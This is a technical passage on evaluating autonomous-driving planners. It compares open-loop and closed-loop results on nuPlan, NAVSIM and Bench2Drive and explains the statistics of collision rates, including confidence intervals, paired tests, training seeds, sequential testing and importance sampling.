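In a closed-loop test, the other vehicles can either follow their recorded paths or use a driver model to respond to the ego vehicle, for example by braking. nuPlan offers both versions and calls them non-reactive and reactive.

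Suppose a human driver drove at 10 m/s in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and a planner that plans 3 seconds ahead makes one of three mistakes on the same road.

| Mistake | One plan against the recording | Replayed vehicles | Reacting vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 8 m/s with a car 15 metres behind | no collision | hit from behind after 7.5 seconds | no collision |
| Always steers half a degree too far left | no collision | leaves the lane after 9 seconds | leaves the lane after 9 seconds |
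| Cuts in 8 metres ahead of a car that is 5 m/s faster | collision after 1.6 seconds | collision after 1.6 seconds | the other car brakes at 1.6 m/s², no collision |

The open-loop test misses the steering error because each plan starts from the human driver's position. After 3 seconds, the car would be only 0.26 metres off course, and then the test resets it. In closed loop, the error keeps growing. Replay causes the collision in the first row, since almost any real driver would slow down. nuPlan's at-fault rule removes this kind of collision from the score, but not every collision that replay causes. The reacting setting may give too favourable a result in the third row, because its simulated drivers always notice the car that cuts in.

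Most reactive nuPlan tests use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle in front. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give a vehicle's acceleration as

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,(1-r^{\delta}-q^{2}),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration limit, $r$ the vehicle's speed divided by its target speed, $q$ the safety margin divided by the gap to the vehicle in front, and $\delta$ an exponent, usually 4. With $a=1$ m/s², a vehicle at half its target speed accelerates at 0.7 m/s² if the gap is twice the margin and brakes at 3.1 m/s² if the gap is half the margin. IDM only controls speed. Each vehicle stays on the centreline of its lane, so it cannot swerve or edge past an obstacle. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed traffic as excessively aggressive and IDM traffic as unrealistically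 passive.

### Planners that see only their own motion

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues showed that a planner can do well in an open-loop test on nuScenes with very little information. They trained a small network on only the car's own motion and past path, and it matched leading planners that use cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* repeated the experiment without the past path, which a human driver had produced. The network received only the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a command such as "turn left". In the table, UniAD and VAD receive the car's own motion as well as camera images.

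| Planner | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate | Rate of crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

A network that gets no camera images, and so cannot detect other vehicles, has the same collision rate as UniAD. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed usually works. The car's motion also contains information about the traffic, because the recorded human driver may already be braking for another car. In closed loop, the motion would come from the planner's own decisions, so it would no longer provide this information. Only the rate of crossing the road edge, a metric the study added, is clearly worse for the network without cameras.

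When VAD was given blank images, its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, still only half the rate of driving straight on. When the images were left intact but the speed reported to VAD was halved, its collision rate rose to 1.71%. VAD evidently relied far more on the reported speed than on the images.

Open-loop collision rates are also easy to lower in ways that make other metrics worse. UniAD has an optional final step that moves the plan away from other road users. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the road-edge crossing rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

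### The reversal on nuPlan

nuPlan's open-loop score measures how far an 8-second plan deviates from the human driver's path and heading. Dauner and colleagues found that planners with high open-loop scores tended to have low closed-loop scores. PDM-Open is a small learned network that sees the centreline of the route and the car's own motion, but no other road users. PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner that NAVSIM uses as its reference for progress.

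| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM as a planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| IDM with a tenth of the acceleration | 48 | 66 | 54 |

A poster by the same researchers, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, gives PDM-Closed an open-loop score of 44 instead of 42, which does not change the ranking.

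PDM-Closed has an advantage in closed loop because it chooses among 15 candidate paths using a function that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. The reversal does not depend on this advantage, because IDM has no such function and still beats PDM-Open by more than 20 points in closed loop. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors compounded until it left the road.

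PDM-Hybrid shows most directly that the open-loop score can change without any change in driving. It keeps the first 2 seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and corrects the rest with a learned network. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds, so both planners drive identically, but the correction doubles the open-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues applied the correction to the whole plan, the open-loop score rose from 84 to 87, and the closed-loop score in IDM traffic fell from 92 to 58.

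These results show that distance from the human path is a poor measure of driving. They leave open whether an open-loop test that checks for collisions, road departures and progress, as NAVSIM does, would be better.

### NAVSIM compared with Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes with reacting traffic. Eight planners had complete results.

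| Planner | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress | PDM Score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.71 |
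| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.81 |

The rank correlation with the closed-loop Driving Score is 0.90 for the PDM Score, 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for at-fault collisions. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For distance from the human path, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the values they list give −0.14. Either figure is too weak to be useful with so few planners, so NAVSIM predicts the closed-loop ranking much better than this distance does.

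The collision score is the weakest predictor of the five, partly because it hardly varies. Seven of the eight planners score between 97.8 and 98.6. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying the on-road score by progress, with no collision term, gives the same correlation of 0.90 as the full PDM Score.

With only eight planners, a single one can change these results considerably. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises to 0.67 for collisions, 0.89 for progress and 0.93 for staying on the road, so staying on the road replaces progress as the best single predictor of closed-loop results.

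### Why SafeDrive drops to fifth

SafeDrive has the best results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 collisions in 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. Yet the planner ranks fifth by Driving Score. Wang and colleagues argue that it avoids collisions by driving cautiously, then loses points on Bench2Drive for slow driving and timeouts.

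The NAVSIM results do not support this explanation, since Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress than SafeDrive there and still overtake it in the ranking. SafeDrive also does better than both on all three safety measures, and comfort is almost perfect for all eight planners. No formula that rewards higher subscores could therefore explain why SafeDrive ranks below the other two.

Bench2Drive may not have penalised slow driving, since Wang and colleagues state that the scores come from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which reports speed separately. But the appendix of the SafeDrive paper leaves some doubt because it lists "too slow" as a penalty, with a factor of 0.70. The scores that the SafeDrive paper gives for UniAD, VAD and Hydra-MDP are those from the protocol without this penalty.

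The appendix may simply repeat CARLA's standard list. If Kim and colleagues did apply the penalty to SafeDrive, its score isn't comparable with the others, and its drop to fifth could be an artefact of the penalty. Without the penalty, a gain like Hydra-NeXt's 8 points would put SafeDrive at about 75, ahead of Hydra-NeXt and just behind VADv2.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that slight slowness can build up over a route of several minutes, as the car misses a green light, waits through the red, falls behind schedule and eventually times out. This is unlikely on Bench2Drive's routes, which are about 150 metres long with one dangerous situation each, according to *iPad* (2025). At 5 m/s, such a route takes 30 seconds, and driving 10% slower adds about 3 seconds. SafeDrive's appendix gives a limit of 4 minutes per scenario. A car would have to average about 0.6 m/s to reach that limit, which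 could happen if it got stuck but not if it were only slightly slow.

Faster driving does not reliably raise the Driving Score either. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests one version of UniAD, trained with CLAP-AD, under different rules for choosing among the speeds it rates as safe. Choosing the fastest instead of the median raised Bench2Drive's efficiency metric from 176 to 253, but lowered the Driving Score from 74.29 to 69.53 and the success rate from 49.09% to 40.45%. Although the test covers only one planner, it shows that caution can help on these routes.

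A more plausible explanation is that the two SafeDrive scores belong to different networks. Kim and colleagues trained one version on real recordings for NAVSIM, with three cameras and 4-second plans, and another on CARLA data for Bench2Drive, with four cameras and 3-second plans. Both learn from labels that mark which road users each candidate path would hit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hydra-NeXt* that vehicles randomly disappear from Bench2Drive's data, so a path straight through a visible car can be labelled "safe" if that car later vanishes. They suspect that this is why safety rules improved their own planner less on Bench2Drive than on NAVSIM. SafeDrive relies heavily on such labels, so the same flaw could have lowered its Bench2Drive score.

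Chance may also have contributed to the 7-point gap between SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt. Wang and colleagues estimate that Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and most published scores come from a single run. Counting SafeDrive's infractions by type would help to decide between these explanations, since a cautious planner would mostly time out or block traffic, while one with poor training labels would mostly crash.

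### New cities and imprecise control

A closed-loop test can also be too easy if its scenes resemble the training data. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners on 1,182 scenes they converted from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. These scenes have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. Drones also record road users that a car's sensors would miss behind other vehicles, so fewer objects are missing from the simulation when the tested car leaves the recorded path.

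PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner were trained with imitation learning, and PLUTO adds hand-written rules. CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning, and PDM-Closed is rule-based. On nuPlan's usual scenes with replayed traffic, all five planners scored between 84 and 94. The table gives their results in the new scenes, with the replayed human drive for comparison.

| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Score, IDM traffic | At-fault collisions, replayed | At-fault collisions, IDM |
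|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 72.6 | 70.3 | 10.8% | 15.6% |
| PDM-Closed | 48.1 | 50.0 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Diffusion Planner | 37.5 | 49.4 | 21.1% | 28.0% |
| PLUTO | 36.7 | 63.0 | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| PlanTF | 34.0 | 49.4 | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| Human drive | 90.7 | 71.6 | 0% | 21.8% |

PDM-Closed leads PLUTO by 11 points in replayed traffic and trails it by 13 in IDM traffic. PLUTO's gain in IDM traffic comes mainly from progress. It covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in 53% of scenes with replayed traffic and in 83% with IDM traffic. nuPlan heavily penalises a planner that falls short of this minimum, so a planner's score rises sharply when it stands still less often. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that PLUTO benefits from the larger safety margins that IDM vehicles may leave, but its collision rate hardly changes between the two kinds of traffic.

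The ranking by collision rate also depends on the type of traffic. CaRL and PDM-Closed tie in replayed traffic, but in IDM traffic CaRL has more than 1.5 times as many collisions as PDM-Closed. Three of the five planners collide more often when other vehicles react, so reacting traffic does not necessarily make a test easier.

CaRL's lead in the overall score may partly reflect its training reward, which resembles the nuPlan score. Canevaro and colleagues loosened several limits for the new scenes because the human drives scored only about 65 under the original limits, compared with about 90 under the new ones. For example, a car may leave the road by up to 3 metres, instead of 0.3, before this counts as a violation. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from nuPlan's usual scenes. The looser limits should have made the test easier, but four of the five planners still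 lost more than 40 points in replayed traffic.

A second test measured how well the planners recover from errors. Canevaro and colleagues added random disturbances to the acceleration and steering commands on nuPlan's usual scenes. One kind was independent at every time step. The other drifted, so a disturbance to the left tended to stay to the left for about half a second. With their settings, the drifting disturbance was only about half as large at a typical moment, but it lowered scores more. In replayed traffic, the strongest independent disturbance lowered Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 63.4, and the strongest drifting one lowered it to 52.9. CaRL's score fell only from 93.9 to 88.4 with the independent disturbance and to 87.1 with the drifting one.

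PLUTO and PDM-Closed scored nearly the same without disturbances (92.9 and 92.8), but under the strongest drift PLUTO scored 63.4 and PDM-Closed 70.5. Even a closed-loop test can therefore miss differences in how planners handle compounding errors if it assumes perfect control.

### Whose reactions?

The human drive in the last row of the *Shift & Drift* table has no at-fault collisions in replayed traffic because *Shift & Drift* removed the scenes where it had any. In IDM traffic, the same drive causes a collision in more than a fifth of scenes, because the human driver was responding to the recorded traffic, which the IDM vehicles have replaced. Replaying the ego vehicle among new traffic causes the same problem as replaying recorded traffic around a new planner.

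The score of the replayed human drive is therefore a useful check on a traffic model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced IDM with a learned traffic model whose vehicles can adjust their path as well as their speed. On one set of scenes, the human drive's score rose from 75.86 to 94.25, Diffusion Planner's rose from 83.21 to 88.46, and the score of IDM as a planner fell from 72.42 to 70.75. Diffusion Planner thus outscored the human drive in IDM traffic but scored below it in the learned traffic, and the second ranking is more believable. However, a model that only repeated the recording would also give the human drive a high score, so developers need to test separately whether the vehicles respond when the planner's car departs from the recorded drive.

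Diffusion Planner scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic, whereas CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6. *CaRL* (2025) attributes Diffusion Planner's drop to the difficulty imitation planners have in adapting to traffic that differs from their training data. That may be true, but Diffusion Planner's recovery in the learned traffic suggests that part of the drop came from IDM's unnatural driving.

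A planner's score also depends on how the reacting vehicles drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested the imitation model SMART as a planner in eight kinds of traffic. In the harder of two sets of scenes, it scored 37.65 with replayed traffic, 34.86 with aggressive vehicles and 21.49 with cautious ones. In the easier set, the corresponding scores were 49.59, 47.52 and 42.79. Cautious traffic may have blocked its way more often. A collision rate or score in reactive traffic is therefore incomplete without the name of the traffic model.

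### Accurate forecasts and safe plans

Open-loop accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a single component. Many planners rely on a separate motion predictor, which forecasts where other road users will go. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested six learned predictors in two planners on 50 nuPlan scenes where the car had to interact with another road user. The simpler planner uses only the most likely forecast, while the other plans for several possible futures and delays choosing between them.

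| Predictor | Average forecast error | Collisions, simpler planner | Collisions, planner with several futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% |

MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, ranks fifth of the six predictors for open-loop accuracy. It has the fewest collisions and the highest overall score with the planner that considers several futures, but the most collisions with the simpler planner. The collision rankings rest on few collisions, since 2% is one of the 50 scenes and 8% is four. The choice of planner has a larger effect than the choice of predictor, and the planner that considers several futures has a lower collision rate with every predictor. Even with perfect forecasts, the simpler planner collides in six scenes.

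Bouzidi and colleagues used replayed traffic so that every predictor faced the same behaviour. This also makes a perfect forecast possible, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Real drivers respond to the car, so a good forecast would have to depend on the car's plan.

### When open-loop tests are useful

A closed-loop test of one model in CARLA takes hours, and repeated runs give different scores. An open-loop test is much faster and gives nearly the same result every time. It also uses real camera images and real traffic. As *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* points out, both are still hard to reproduce in simulation, so a closed-loop failure may be due to the simulation instead of the planner.

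Bench2Drive supplies different route information in training and testing. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the point the car should head for was typically 5 metres ahead and moved smoothly in the training data, but in the test it was about ten times as far away and jumped by tens of metres. When they matched the test to the training data, with the planners unchanged and the controller's steering override switched off, UniAD's Driving Score on 10 routes rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

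Open-loop tests are most reliable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo report in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together, following a power law, as developers added data and computing power to one family of models. The relationship did not hold between different designs. A developer can therefore use open-loop error to decide which versions of a planner to simulate, but a comparison with a competitor's planner needs closed-loop results from the same scenes and traffic model.

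## How many runs a reported rate needs

Even when two planners are tested on the same scenes with the same traffic model, their measured collision rates can differ by chance. A reported collision rate is an estimate of the true rate, the share of runs with a collision in an unlimited number of such runs. The estimate may be further from the true rate when there are fewer runs.

### Intervals for rare events

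Suppose each of $n$ runs has the same probability $p$ of a collision, independently of the others, and $k$ of them contain one. The exact 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 .$$

The upper limit $p_U$ is the true rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of $k$ or fewer collisions, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of $k$ or more. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

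In the 50 nuPlan scenes described earlier, MTR-Mini had one collision, which gives an interval from 0.05% to 10.6%, and MTR had four, which gives an interval from 2.2% to 19.2%. The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly with so few collisions. For one collision in 50 runs, it gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, and for none it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true collision rate were known to be zero.

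A test without collisions does set an upper limit on the true rate. The probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$, so the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing them satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 runs without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is 5.8%. A planner that collides in one run out of 17 on average could therefore complete all 50 without a collision. This limit puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper side because the rate cannot be below zero. Putting 2.5% on each side, as in the interval above, would raise the limit to 7.1%.

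For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the rule of three:

$$-np\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

It takes about 300 collision-free runs to show that the collision rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

### Comparing two planners

Suppose planner A has a collision rate of 3.5% and planner B one of 4.0%, each from 5,000 independent runs. With 175 and 200 collisions, the normal approximation is good enough, and the standard error of the difference is

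$$\sqrt{\frac{0.035\times0.965}{5000}+\frac{0.040\times0.960}{5000}}=0.0038 .$$

The difference of 0.5 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally safe planners would differ by at least this much in about 19% of such tests, so the result does not establish which planner is safer. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to +1.2 percentage points. If the true rates were 3.5% and 4.0%, a developer would need about 23,000 runs of each planner for an 80% chance of a significant result. The collision rate of Wang, Gursoy and colleagues' drone rose from 3.3% to 3.7% when it had ten devices to visit instead of five, but that rise is only 1.1 standard errors.

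A large results table will also contain some differences that look significant by chance. Ten planners make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally safe and a reader tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ.

### When runs are not independent

These formulas assume that runs are independent. Runs that share a map, a scenario or a group of drones tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than an independent run would. For example, repeating a scene ten times with a deterministic planner and simulator gives the same result ten times.

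If the runs come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If results on the same map have a correlation of only 0.05, 5,000 runs split evenly across 50 maps are equivalent to 840 independent runs. Adding maps would help far more than adding runs on the same maps. The same applies to the eight-drone teams described earlier, whose 400 results came from only 50 trials. Researchers can account for this correlation by resampling whole maps or whole teams when they calculate an interval, as Sahu and colleagues did with their roadworks layouts.

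It helps to test planners on the same scenes, so that none gets an easier set by luck. Hajizadeh and colleagues gave every method the same start, goal and obstacles in each run. The obstacles also moved the same way for every method, because they did not react to the robot.

For a paired test like this, the scenes in which both planners collide or neither does cancel out. If only A collides in $b$ scenes and only B in $c$, the difference in standard errors is approximately

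$$z=\frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}} .$$

The table applies this to A and B with the same totals as before, 175 and 200 collisions, but on 5,000 shared scenes. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| Both collide | Only A collides | Only B collides | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 168 | 193 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 75 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 25 | 50 | 2.9 |

Chance alone would produce seven shared collisions, and in that case pairing gains nothing. If the planners mostly fail in the same scenes, the same two collision rates are enough to show which one collides less often. Readers cannot tell from the two rates alone which row applies, so a paper should also report $b$ and $c$ or publish the result of each scene.

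When there are very few collisions, an exact calculation replaces the formula. In the same 50 scenes, MTR-Mini failed in one and MTR in four. The evidence for a difference is strongest if MTR also failed in the scene where MTR-Mini did. Their results would then differ in three scenes, all favoring MTR-Mini, but two equally good predictors would split three such scenes 3–0 in one direction or the other a quarter of the time.

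### Repeated runs and training seeds

More runs of one trained planner give a better estimate of its collision rate. They don't show how that rate would change if the developer retrained the planner with a different training seed (the random starting point for training). Repeated runs are enough for an operator who will deploy that particular planner, but a paper that claims one training method is better than another also needs results from several seeds.

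Suppose a method's true collision rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a researcher trains $S$ planners and tests each in $n$ separate runs. The standard error of the average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{S\,n}} .$$

With a collision rate of 20% and $\sigma$ of 3 percentage points, 5,000 runs of a single planner give a standard error of 3.1 points for the method. Using three planners with 500 runs each lowers it to 2.0 points with only 1,500 runs in total.

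The usual minimum in CARLA is to repeat each evaluation three times and average the results. Planners that drive from camera images often vary a lot between training runs, so they may need three training seeds with three evaluations each. Many recent papers nevertheless report results from only one training seed.

Hajizadeh and colleagues trained their mobile-robot planner, OASIS, and two variants of it with three seeds each. OASIS chooses intermediate goals for a conventional controller and receives a signal showing whether the controller recently failed to find a solution. Neither variant receives this signal, and one also has no penalty for such failures in its training reward.

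| Training seed | OASIS | No signal | No signal, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 75.8% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| 123 | 77.4% | 69.2% | 72.8% |
| 456 | 76.2% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Average success rate | 76.5% | 69.9% | 71.6% |

OASIS leads with all three seeds, and its smallest lead, 4.6 points, is well above the 1.6-point difference between its own best and worst seeds. Without such large gaps, winning all three comparisons would be weak evidence, because one of two equally good methods would do so a quarter of the time by chance.

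Each figure comes from 500 runs, which alone gives the 76.5% success rate a standard error of just under 2 points. The spread between seeds is smaller than that, probably because all the versions faced the same scenes. A new set of 500 scenes could raise or lower all the figures together, so the close agreement between seeds does not show that 76.5% is accurate to within a point.

In their main comparison with other methods, Hajizadeh and colleagues report OASIS's score from the best of the three seeds, 77.4%. Picking the best seed on the same runs used for the reported result favours methods with more seeds. The effect here is only 0.9 points, compared with OASIS's lead of 8.6 points over the best method outside this group, but it would matter if the scores were close. Developers can avoid it by choosing the seed on one set of scenes and reporting results on another.

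Zimmerlin and colleagues also give the spread over three training seeds for some of their results. When they stopped giving rare target speeds extra weight in training, TransFuser++ improved from a Driving Score of 82 ± 1 to 85 ± 0 on short CARLA routes. Training the perception part of the model first gave 87 ± 1. The ± values are standard deviations. With three seeds, a 95% interval is about 2.5 times as wide on each side, so the interval for 87 ± 1 is roughly 84.5 to 89.5. They also describe a longer laser-scanner range as a small improvement because it scored 86 instead of 85. They list no spread for that result, and a one-point gain from a single seed could easily be chance.

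### Stopping a test early

Robot trials are slow, so researchers look at the results as they come in. An ordinary significance test assumes they fixed the number of trials in advance. If they test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, two equal planners will appear to differ about 14% of the time. With ten tests, the figure is 19%.

A sequential test lets an evaluator check the results after each trial and stop early, while still limiting the risk of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for comparing two robot policies, the learned models that choose a robot's actions. The evaluator first sets the acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, a program marks which of the possible pairs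 of success counts should end the test, spreading the 5% risk evenly over the planned trials. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator looks up the current pair to see whether to declare a winner or continue.

The test limits the risk of ever wrongly declaring the new policy better to the chosen level, whatever the true success rates are and however often the evaluator checks the results. If the trials run out without a decision, the evaluator cannot declare a winner, but this does not show that the policies are equal.

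When a robot folded a towel, one version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a version with more training succeeded in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each, or after 23 if the evaluator had allowed for up to 500 trials in advance. Two published models that put a carrot on a plate had closer success rates, 68% and 76% in 100 trials each, and no test could distinguish them. If those were the true rates, Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would have to allow for about 500 trials of each model.

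Their largest saving came from comparing two policies on three simulated tasks.

| Task | Success rates | Trials of each policy before STEP decides |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 |
| Aubergine in basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3.0% | 225 |

STEP needed a total of 392 trials of each policy, up to 32% fewer than two earlier sequential tests, which needed 554 and 578. Fixed batches of 500 required 1,500. The last row is the most like a comparison of collision rates because the event is rare. In that row, the earlier test that relies on a normal approximation needed 417 trials.

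STEP works for any yes-or-no result, so a developer could use it for collisions. It assumes independent trials from one set of conditions, but the towel test used five starting positions ten times each. The result therefore holds for those five positions and is weaker evidence about others. Each policy was also a single trained model, so the guarantee does not extend to new training seeds. Because a test tends to stop when one policy has done unusually well by chance, the success rates at that point usually exaggerate the gap between policies.

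### Matching the human fatality rate

For deaths on the road, no practical number of test runs is enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If $R=1-1.09\times10^{-8}$ is the probability of completing a mile without a death, the confidence after $n$ such miles is $C=1-R^n$, so

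$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

for 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, since $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ is also 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the same fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Less serious events take far fewer miles to measure. The fleet could show that it crashes no more often than human drivers, who have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, by driving 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which would take about a month.

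*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for the longer distances, because tests that long would include dozens of deaths.

A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raises a more important objection: the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage, although no company would put one on the road without earlier evidence of safety. Suppose that evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities, that the car has a tenth of the human death rate or ten times that rate. After 30 million miles without a death, the probability of the worse case falls from 50% to about 4%. So few miles are enough only if rates between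 those two are ruled out, and that assumption needs to be justified. The original calculation is still useful for identifying safety claims based on far too little driving.

### Sampling dangerous scenes more often

Simulation offers another way to reduce the mileage. Most miles contain no danger, so a developer can test dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. This method is called importance sampling. If scene $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, and $c(x)$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then

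$$\sum_x c(x)P(x)=\sum_x c(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i).$$

The left-hand equation shows that the estimate $\hat p$ is right on average because the weight $P/q$ exactly undoes the change in sampling. The test must include every kind of scene in which a collision could happen, since a scene with $q(x)=0$ never enters the sum.

Suppose a car cuts in sharply in one of every 1,000 ordinary scenes, and planner A collides in 10% of these and never otherwise. Its true rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary scenes would probably contain no collision at all. The developer instead makes half of the 1,000 test scenes cut-ins. A then has about 50 collisions. Each one has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, so the estimate is

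$$\hat p=\frac{50\times0.002}{1000}=0.0001 ,$$

which is the true rate. An ordinary test would need about 526,000 scenes for the same precision.

Without the weights, the result would be 5%, which is 500 times too high. The ranking of planners can also be wrong, because this factor differs between them. For example, planner B handles cut-ins better than A but occasionally collides in other scenes.

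| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate in cut-ins | 10% | 5% |
| Collision rate in other scenes | 0% | 0.02% |
| Unweighted rate, half of scenes cut-ins | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Rate in ordinary traffic | 0.010% | 0.025% |

B looks twice as safe as A in the hard test but collides 2.5 times as often in ordinary traffic. Weighting corrects this only on average. B has a 90% chance of no collision in the 500 other scenes, which would make its weighted estimate about 0.005%, lower than A's. A single collision there, with a weight of 2, would add 0.2%, eight times the true rate. Importance sampling works well only if the developer knows roughly where the planner fails, and developers of learned planners may not know this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of crashes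 with automated cars involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied the method to simulated motorway traffic. At each moment, their program estimates which nearby vehicle could most plausibly cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles behave as in recorded traffic. The program changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the tested car. It also draws some of the chosen vehicle's manoeuvres from their ordinary probabilities, in case its estimate of where a planner fails is wrong.

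For a car controlled by standard driving formulas, the number of 400-metre tests needed for a given precision fell from 43.9 million to 87,400, a speed-up of about 500. For one trained by reinforcement learning, it fell from 141 million to 23,200, a speed-up of about 6,000. The learned planner had fewer accidents, and the method speeds up testing more when the event is rarer. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) had already found this pattern, with a speed-up of five orders of magnitude for crashes but a much smaller one for near-conflicts.

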